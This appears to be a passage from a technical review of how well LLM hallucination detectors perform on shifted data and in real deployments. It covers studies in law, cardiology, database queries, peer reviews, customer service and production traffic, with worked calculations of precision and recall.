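The fall from 0.835 probably overstates how much skill the detector lost. The benchmark averages F1 over examples and appears to give a full score for leaving a clean answer unflagged. Most RAGTruth summaries are clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would also score well on them. Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini to reason about each answer, without training it for the task. Its scores were steadier, with F1 between 0.40 and 0.60 on all six tasks. It never matched the trained detector on RAGTruth, but a developer checking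 text unfamiliar to that detector might reasonably prefer GPT-5-mini.

More varied training data can fix some of these failures. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector to mark the faulty parts of GPT-4o-mini's maths solutions. Its F1 on flawed solutions was 64.6 out of 100, but on the same model's code it fell to 49.4 and 41.3 on two benchmarks. Adding code to the training data raised the code scores to 73.6 and 70.2 and left the maths score unchanged.

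Poor performance on a new answering model was harder to fix. On maths solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the detector's F1 was 41.4, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised it only to 42.5. The detector had transferred well to solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Qwen model, so the difficulty seems specific to Gemini. Gemini's mistakes may be subtler, or its faulty passages may be shorter, which would lower F1 even for an equally good detector.

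### When detectors disagree about which model is better

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied several detectors to the outputs of 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The detectors included measures of similarity to a source text, a classifier called Critic trained on dialogue, and GPT-4 prompted to act as a judge. They often gave conflicting results about whether larger models hallucinate less, both on answers to TruthfulQA and on a set of dialogues. For example, Critic's scores changed significantly with model size on TruthfulQA but not on the dialogues, while GPT-4's changed significantly on both.

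Gemma models, for example, often declined to answer, which gave them low scores for similarity to the source but good scores from Critic and GPT-4. A developer using the similarity measure would reject a cautious model that scored well on the other two.

The 37 models' answers had no human labels, so this part of the study shows that the detectors disagree but not which is right. To test accuracy, Kulkarni and colleagues used existing labels on five other sets of responses. Critic's weighted F1 was 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets of dialogue similar to its training data, but 0.49 and 0.53 on two parts of HaluEval, about the same as guessing. GPT-4's scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The paper describes all the labels as human annotations, but those in HaluEval mostly mark the answers that ChatGPT deliberately made false. Critic may have scored poorly there partly because the errors were artificial.

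Two of the other measures flagged every response in two dialogue datasets. Most of those responses were hallucinations, so the measures usually agreed with the labels and seemed to perform as well as more accurate detectors. On traffic with few errors, almost all of their flags would be false alarms.

### Other languages

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors, like language models, do worse in languages with little training data. It covered English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English and 66% lower in Urdu, but the AUROC of a probe trained separately in each language was only 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu.

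On three sets of factual questions, probes trained only on English did much worse in the other languages, with an average AUROC 20% to 38% below their English score. Their AUROC was about 0.80–0.84 in English but 0.52–0.56 in Urdu, little better than chance. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss. On questions about capitals, for instance, the gap between English and Urdu shrank from 35% to 14%.

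A developer can therefore expect a probe to work in a new language if it can be trained on labelled answers in that language, but not otherwise. Some of the apparent loss in detection may come from the labels, which were less reliable outside English. The researchers marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, and when they checked this rule, it was right for more than 95% of English answers but only about 88% of the others.

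Each factual set also used a single question template, such as "What is the capital of X?" A probe could learn which kinds of places the model tends to get wrong and score well without detecting anything about the answer. This would help explain why a separately trained probe did well in every language.

### Medical specialties and small devices

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested semantic entropy on 1,810 medical exam questions from 11 specialties. Each question came with four options, and the models wrote out an answer naming one of them. The researchers grouped the sampled answers by the chosen option, which avoids having to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

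GPT-4.1 answered about 90% of questions correctly in most specialties, but semantic entropy often separated its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well. The AUROC was 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and about 0.75 in gastroenterology, infectious diseases, neurology and obstetrics, though it reached 0.90 in cardiology and 0.95 in clinical psychology. GPT-4.1-mini answered 83% of gastroenterology questions correctly, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.61 on those questions. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 42% of all the questions correctly, but semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for that model.

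The differences between specialties are less certain than they look because GPT-4.1 made few errors, about 15 on the 145 cardiology questions and six or seven on the 106 clinical psychology questions. With 15 errors, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.15. Llama's AUROC of 0.87 is also not directly comparable with the figures for single specialties, because it pools all of them, which can raise AUROC. Within single specialties, though, the small Llama model often had the best AUROC.

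The claim that detector rankings reverse on phones and laptops rests on an even smaller sample. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two models, Llama and Qwen, each with about 3 billion parameters and compressed to run on modest hardware. Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama's answers to 200 TriviaQA questions and first on Qwen's. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.80.

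However, Llama gave only 12 correct answers and Qwen only five, according to the study's labels. The reversal could easily be due to chance. The detectors' confidence intervals overlap for both models, and two random orderings of four items would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

The labels are also doubtful. An accuracy of 2.5% to 6% is very low for TriviaQA. In the test by Darshan and colleagues, a larger Llama model answered 71% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries. Mittal and Mittal labelled answers mainly by exact match, which probably rejected correct answers that contained extra words. Retesting a detector on the model it will be used with is sensible, but this experiment adds little support for that advice.

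### Whether errors become harder to detect as models improve

Better training may remove a model's guesses before it removes the false facts that the model has learned firmly. The remaining errors would then be fewer but harder for agreement methods to find. The results of Darshan and colleagues show how large this effect could be. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 for repeated errors, which were 66.5% of the total, and 0.927 for the rest. The overall AUROC is the weighted average:

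0.665 × 0.546 + 0.335 × 0.927 ≈ 0.67.

If repeated errors rose to 90% of the total and nothing else changed, the benchmark score would fall to 0.58, even though the model would be more accurate and the detector no worse at either kind of error.

Some results are consistent with this. All four models in that study made the fewest errors on TriviaQA and had the highest share of repeated errors there. The strong ranking by the small Llama model in the medical study also fits, since a model that often guesses should often contradict itself.

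Models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in how often they repeat the same error. LLaDA and Dream were wrong on almost the same share of TriviaQA questions, 50.0% and 49.5%, but repeated errors made up 77% of LLaDA's hallucinations and 30% of Dream's. Among the questions both models got wrong, only LLaDA repeated its error in 181 cases, and only Dream did in 17. How a model was built and trained can therefore affect how often it repeats errors much more than its accuracy does.

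In the medical study, the more accurate of the ten open models tended to have higher AUROCs, with a correlation of about 0.5. Among the three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 was the most accurate and had the highest average AUROC over ten specialties, at 0.81, compared with about 0.75 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. These averages exclude speech-language pathology, where every model was close to guessing. In the language study, the models made far more errors outside English, but those errors were not easier to detect.

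On this evidence, errors do not reliably become harder to rank as models improve. Errors that a particular model repeats are a problem for agreement methods, but other signals may help detect them. For LLaDA and Dream, Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on how each answer developed over the passes, and its AUROC on repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79. Testoni and Calixto found that the length of a reasoning model's working, combined with how often it asked itself questions and wrote "Wait", predicted errors nearly as well as semantic entropy while requiring only one answer.

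None of these studies tests a leading model from 2026. Researchers need to ask a more accurate model more questions to collect enough of its errors.

### What simulated shifts leave out

Most of these experiments change one condition at a time. A real user might write in Hindi, make typing errors, refer to an earlier answer and ask for a page of advice, all in one message. A detector could work well under each condition separately but fail when they are combined, and testing every combination would quickly become impractical.

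Researchers also choose questions with known answers, because they need labels. This excludes questions that rest on a false assumption, concern very recent events or have several defensible answers. A model's sampled answers to such questions may disagree without any of them being wrong, which would raise the false positive rate of a detector that relies on agreement between samples. Switching from trivia to maths doesn't fill this gap, because each question still has a single right answer.

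The simulations also don't capture changes over time. A company may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a search tool, and users may then start asking different questions. Each change can shift the detector's scores, but without new labels the developer can see only that the detector is flagging more or fewer answers. If the share of flagged answers rises from 5% to 8%, the model may be making more mistakes, the threshold may no longer fit, or users may have begun to ask questions with more than one good answer.

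## Detectors tested on real conversations, documents and working systems

Researchers can also test a detector on text that wasn't created for testing. The results are a good guide to performance in deployment if the text arose naturally, errors are as common as in ordinary use, and the detector's flags decide what happens to each answer. Chatbot transcripts written by expert testers only partly meet the first condition. Measurements on production traffic meet the first two.

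### A legal-advice chatbot tested by lawyers

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints against companies. The chatbot retrieves legal documents and writes its answers with Llama 3.1 8B. Legal experts held 115 conversations with it, each about a particular legal problem and averaging seven turns. The chatbot produced the errors itself, but the experts chose the questions, so its error rate may be different with consumers. The detectors ran on the finished transcripts rather than live.

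Two of the detectors, HHEM 2.1 and LettuceDetect, are off-the-shelf tools that check whether retrieved documents support an answer. The third is the researchers' own HalluDetect, which they ran with two language models.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% |
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 55% | 81% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 94% |

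The off-the-shelf tools found nearly every hallucination, but about seven in ten of their flags were false alarms. Many sentences in a conversation don't need support from a document. In one example, the chatbot offered to draft a complaint letter and asked whether the user had any evidence, and LettuceDetect flagged this as hallucinated. A benchmark of short factual answers contains few such sentences, so it can't reveal this weakness.

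HalluDetect deals with the problem in two steps. A language model lists every statement that the documents don't support, then rates each from 1 to 5 for severity, and the system discards anything rated below 4. In an answer about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the first step listed the name and location of a court, two phone numbers and the phrase "feel free to ask". The second step discarded only the phrase.

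The comparison may favour HalluDetect because, according to one part of the paper, the annotators used it to help label the conversations. The labels would then be more likely to omit errors that HalluDetect missed, which would inflate its recall. The labels are less likely to explain the whole gap in precision, since a polite offer of help is plainly not a false statement. HalluDetect still made mistakes that a consumer would notice. It missed an invented address for an airline office and flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the chat.

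### Cardiology answers checked against guidelines

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examined a detector's flags one by one. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, 100 of them based on published patient cases. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each one with passages from European guidelines. The system then rewrote any claim the smaller model judged to contradict the guidelines.

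The errors arose naturally, but their frequency probably doesn't match clinical use. The system was not live, GPT-5.4 was prompted to answer from memory without hedging, and another language model had drafted the questions.

The detector flagged 606 claims on its first pass across four passage-retrieval methods, each run three times. The researchers checked all 606, and a clinician confirmed the ones they considered real errors.

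| What the check found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the detector was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Precision was between 45% and 51%, depending on the retrieval method. A hospital would probably also want to know about claims based on an outdated guideline. Counting those flags (the last row) as useful would raise overall precision from 47% to 53%.

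The system rewrote flagged claims automatically and sometimes turned a correct claim into a wrong one, so false alarms did more damage than they would in a queue for human review, where they mainly waste time. Of the claims still flagged in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them. Developers who let a detector trigger automatic corrections should consider this harm when they assess its false alarms.

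The detector also caught different errors on different runs. Masimov and colleagues identified 59 distinct errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of them, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. They attribute the difference to randomness in the models and recommend running the detector three times. But each run appears to have started from a newly generated answer, so some of the 59 errors may not have occurred in every run. Checking the same answer three times might therefore produce a smaller gain.

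### Database queries at a drug company

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) is about turning epidemiologists' questions into queries on a database of patient records. A wrong query can run normally and return a plausible number, so users may not notice the error. The researchers, who work at Bayer, generate several interpretations of each question and several queries for each interpretation. One score measures how much the interpretations differ. A second, the instability score, measures how much the results vary between queries for the same interpretation.

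On a benchmark with known interpretations, the instability score had an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.600 for an existing score that measures only how varied the results are. In a second test, meant to resemble deployment, the system had to generate the interpretations itself. The instability score's AUROC fell to 0.648, while the existing score's rose to 0.687. The difference in the second test could be due to chance, but the instability score no longer had the large advantage it had on the benchmark.

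A different rule for correctness might explain this, though the lower base rate can't. The benchmark required correct answers under several interpretations, including unlikely ones, while the second test required only a correct final answer to the original question.

Despite its name, the deployment test was run offline. Five models, each in four configurations, answered 109 questions, and 4.4% of the 2,180 answers were wrong. Flagging the answers with above-median values on both scores would send 25% of them to a reviewer and catch 51% of the errors, compared with 25% for random selection. About 9% of the flagged answers would be wrong, as would 2.9% of the rest. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi consider this useful for directing human review but insufficient for fully automated triage. The estimates are also less certain than they would be with 2,180 separate questions, because each question appears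 20 times.

Improving a system after choosing its detector can make the detector less effective. In one case, adding retrieval halved the typical instability score of wrong answers, from 0.104 to 0.052, so the remaining errors were harder to spot with a threshold chosen before the change.

### Peer reviews with 20 known errors

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *HalluPeer*, a benchmark of machine-learning paper reviews into which a language model inserted errors such as wrong numbers. They also tested detectors offline on 1,161 unaltered reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference. These reviews contain errors at a natural rate, although people wrote them rather than a language model. Two experts compared the reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found errors in 20 of the reviews (1.7%).

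| Detector | Found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |

The researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on reviews with inserted errors from a different conference, ICLR 2024. On the NeurIPS part of the benchmark, where about half the reviews contained an inserted error, this detector had 87% precision and 85% recall, which implies a false positive rate of about 13%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision at a 1.7% base rate would be only about 10%, so the rarity of errors accounts for nearly all of the fall from 87% to 7%. The false positive rate also rose, to 22%.

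Claude's result shows that high precision is possible even when errors are this rare. The 85% is a rough estimate because there were so few errors and false alarms, but with three times as many false alarms, Claude's precision would still have been 65%.

The fine-tuned detector found three errors that Claude missed, but it also raised 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra error. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen, so that a person or a stronger model checks only 272 of the 1,161 reviews. Given Claude's figures, that makes sense mainly if running Claude on every review is too expensive or if missing an error would have serious consequences.

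The benchmark understated how well the prompted open models would do on real reviews. Qwen3-32B found 61% of the inserted errors but 95% of the real ones, and its false positive rate fell from about 36% on the benchmark to 30% in the real test. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged about 80% of the benchmark's unaltered reviews but only 33% of the reviews in the real test. The errors that the experts noticed may have been more obvious than the inserted ones, which would explain the higher recall. It wouldn't explain the lower false positive rates, since the benchmark's unaltered reviews are also real. Those might be due to a different prompt or a difference in how much of each paper the model saw.

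These recall figures count only the errors that the two experts found. An error that both the experts and a detector missed doesn't lower the detector's recall, and an error that only the detector flagged counts as a false alarm. A separate check gives some reassurance about errors that only the detector flagged. Experts inspected 200 consecutive flags from a fine-tuned detector on a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11, or 5.5%. If the first pair of experts had overlooked many errors that the detector could find, the confirmed share should have been well above 7%.

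In one of the 11 confirmed errors, a reviewer named the wrong version of a language model. In another, a second reviewer said that a method minimises a quantity it maximises. A language model might make similar mistakes, but probably at a different rate. The test is therefore good evidence of how well detectors find rare errors in long technical documents, but weaker evidence of how well they find a model's own hallucinations.

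### Chats between people and models in 2023

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a benchmark called AuthenHallu from real conversations between people and language models. It contains 400 conversations, each with two questions and two answers, from a public collection of a million chats recorded between April and August 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%).

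The answers are natural, but this base rate does not apply to all chats. The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges and removed toxic chats, very short or long questions, and topics that mainly involved writing stories or code. They grouped the remaining conversations, about 25,600, by topic and took those nearest the centre of each group, which favours typical questions over unusual ones. Hallucination rates ranged from 60% for questions about maths or dates to zero for several kinds of small talk.

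The models are also old. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, produced 46% of the conversations, while GPT-4 produced only five (1.25%). The 31.4% rate is therefore much too high for a current leading model, and newer models may also make different kinds of errors.

Ren and colleagues showed six newer models only each question and its answer, and asked whether the answer contained a hallucination. The last column gives the false positive rates implied by the published results.

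| Detector | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 65% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54% | 72% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 50% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 46% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 28% | 8% |

Qwen3-32B is a useful filter for these chats. A reviewer who read the 256 answers it flagged would find 162 of the 251 hallucinations. If 5% of answers were wrong and the model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would fall from 63% to about 17%.

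Qwen3-32B had the best F1, at 64%. Flagging every answer would give 48%, so Mistral-7B, at 38%, did worse than that. When the researchers scored one human annotator against another, the average F1 was 74%, only ten points above Qwen3-32B.

That comparison is approximate because it covers only the first 200 conversations, which three people labelled. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.591. One annotator labelled the other 200 alone. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes are therefore probably due to disputable labels, and even a detector that was much better in practice might score only slightly higher on this benchmark.

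Detectors that look for false statements also score lower because the definition of a hallucination includes answers that conflict with the user's request rather than with the facts. These make up 85 of the 251 hallucinations. In one, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. The description could be accurate, and a developer might want the model to answer that way.

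A majority vote among several models did not improve on the best single model, which suggests that the models make many of the same mistakes. The results were mixed when detectors were shown the first exchange before judging the second answer. Qwen3-32B's precision rose to 68% while its recall fell to 61%. Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 49% to 61%, but its precision fell from 54% to 39%. Some errors can't be recognised without the rest of the conversation, but developers can't assume that including it will improve a detector.

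### Customer service at ByteDance

*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that answered real ByteDance customers. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on customer-service conversations to judge hallucinations. They used this judge to score answers during development and to penalise hallucinations while training the chatbot, but did not run it live.

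The judge seems to have been useful for training. It flagged hallucinations in 19.7% of difficult test cases for the final chatbot, compared with 32.7% for a version trained without the hallucination penalty (27.7% according to the paper's text, which conflicts with its results table). The same judge supplied both the penalty and the score, so the chatbot may partly have learned to avoid errors that this judge detects.

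Human checks after launch provide more independent evidence. Staff annotated live conversations every day and found hallucinations in fewer than 10%. The paper gives no matching figure for the previous chatbot, so this rate doesn't show how much the judge helped. In live comparisons, the new chatbot resolved more customers' problems than the previous one and passed fewer to human staff. Those gains came from the whole training method, which also rewarded following company policy and using tools correctly.

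The judge agreed with human labels on 82.6% of 5,000 cases, but this doesn't show that it could monitor live conversations. If 10% of conversations contained hallucinations and the judge had the same 17.4% error rate on conversations with and without them, it would flag about 24% of conversations, and only about a third of those flags would be correct.

### Measurements on production traffic

The tests closest to ordinary use measure how often a model is wrong, not how well a detector finds the errors. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 system card, shows that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major incorrect claim, and also gives error rates for individual claims. Both the text and the base rate of errors are natural, but the chart doesn't show that any flag affected what a user saw.

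The base rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, as the claim-level figures show. A gpt-5-thinking response contained 7.2 correct claims on average, and 4.5% of all claims were incorrect. That is about one incorrect claim for every three responses, yet fewer than one response in 20 had a major error. Most of the incorrect claims must have been minor, unless they were concentrated in a few very bad responses. If they were scattered at random, nearly 30% of responses would contain at least one. The base rate for a detector meant to catch any false claim would then be about six times the rate for a detector meant to catch only major errors.

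| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of incorrect claims was about a third higher for o3 than for gpt-5-main, but the share of responses with a major error was almost twice as high. A developer who applies a claim-level base rate to whole responses could therefore badly misjudge a detector's precision.

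According to the news site Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2 describes a later test of models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader that can search the web. GPT-5 Thinking made a major error in 7.3% of responses, compared with 4.8% in the earlier chart, but only 1.1% of its claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5%. The model has the same name in both, so the most likely explanation is a difference in the prompts, the grader or the search settings.

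For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 5.8% of responses contained a major error and 0.8% of claims were incorrect. The earlier example detector, with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, would have a precision of 26% at a base rate of 4.8% and 36% at a base rate of 7.3%. A developer who uses a published error rate should therefore calculate precision for a range of rates.

### Errors in the answers that nobody reads

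None of these studies reports recall for a detector in live use. Precision is fairly easy to measure in a working system, because reviewers read the flagged answers and can record which were wrong. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the errors the detector missed, which are among the answers nobody had a reason to check.

User complaints are not enough to show which errors a detector misses. People report only the errors they notice, and they may overlook a fluent false answer for the same reason the detector did. The solution is to have people check a random sample of unflagged answers.

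In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues did this for claims that the detector had accepted as supported. They drew 300 at random and asked a second model to judge them again. The second model disputed 11. A clinician then checked all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, and so were two of the 89. The simple total, five wrong out of 100, would overstate the error rate because the disputed claims are over-represented. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

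(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 3.2%.

The detector correctly flagged 284 errors and probably missed about 450 among the 14,274 claims it accepted. Excluding the claims it marked as impossible to verify, its recall was therefore about 39% (284 of 736). This estimate is imprecise because the clinician found only five errors. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from 95 to 963, so recall could be between 23% and 75%.

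Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the 1,920 final answers contained a real error after rewriting, but this figure includes only errors that the detector was still flagging. If the missed errors estimated from the sample stayed in the final answers, each in a different one, about 24% of the answers would contain a missed error, or about 5% at the low end of the interval. The system removed many errors, but it can't have reduced the total by as much as the 1.7% figure suggests.

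A deployer can plan a similar check in advance. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, the reviewers know about the 351 errors the detector flagged but have to estimate how many errors are among the 8,699 unflagged answers (the true number is 149).

| Unflagged answers read | Errors they would expect to find | Plausible range for recall | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 54% to 83% | 25 hours |
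| 2,000 | 34 | 63% to 77% | 100 hours |

With a true recall of 70%, even 100 hours of reading leaves a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak evidence that there are none. In the peer-review test, Claude left 1,141 reviews unflagged, and three of them contained known errors. Someone who checked 100 of the unflagged reviews at random would have had only a 24% chance of finding any of the three.

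Reviewers can use their time better by checking more of the answers that are likely to be wrong, as the cardiology team did with its disputed claims. Answers that score just below the threshold are also worth checking more often. Reviewers then have to record how likely each answer was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly. They also need to check a random sample of the answers that look safe, because two detectors can miss the same error. In the cardiology check, two of the five errors were in claims that both models had accepted.

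Mixing flagged and unflagged answers and hiding the flags also helps reviewers apply the same standard to both. If reviewers only skim the unflagged answers, they may miss the same subtle errors the detector missed, which would make the estimated recall too high.

Answers that no person checks can cause a further problem when developers use a detector's output to train its next version. At ByteDance, people checked the answers that the judge flagged as hallucinations. For the answers it considered sound, Gao and colleagues had other language models judge them too, and kept only the cases in which the models agreed. A false answer that all the models judged sound would enter the training data labelled as correct. Having people check a random sample of the unflagged answers would catch some of these mistakes, and their labels could also be used to estimate recall.
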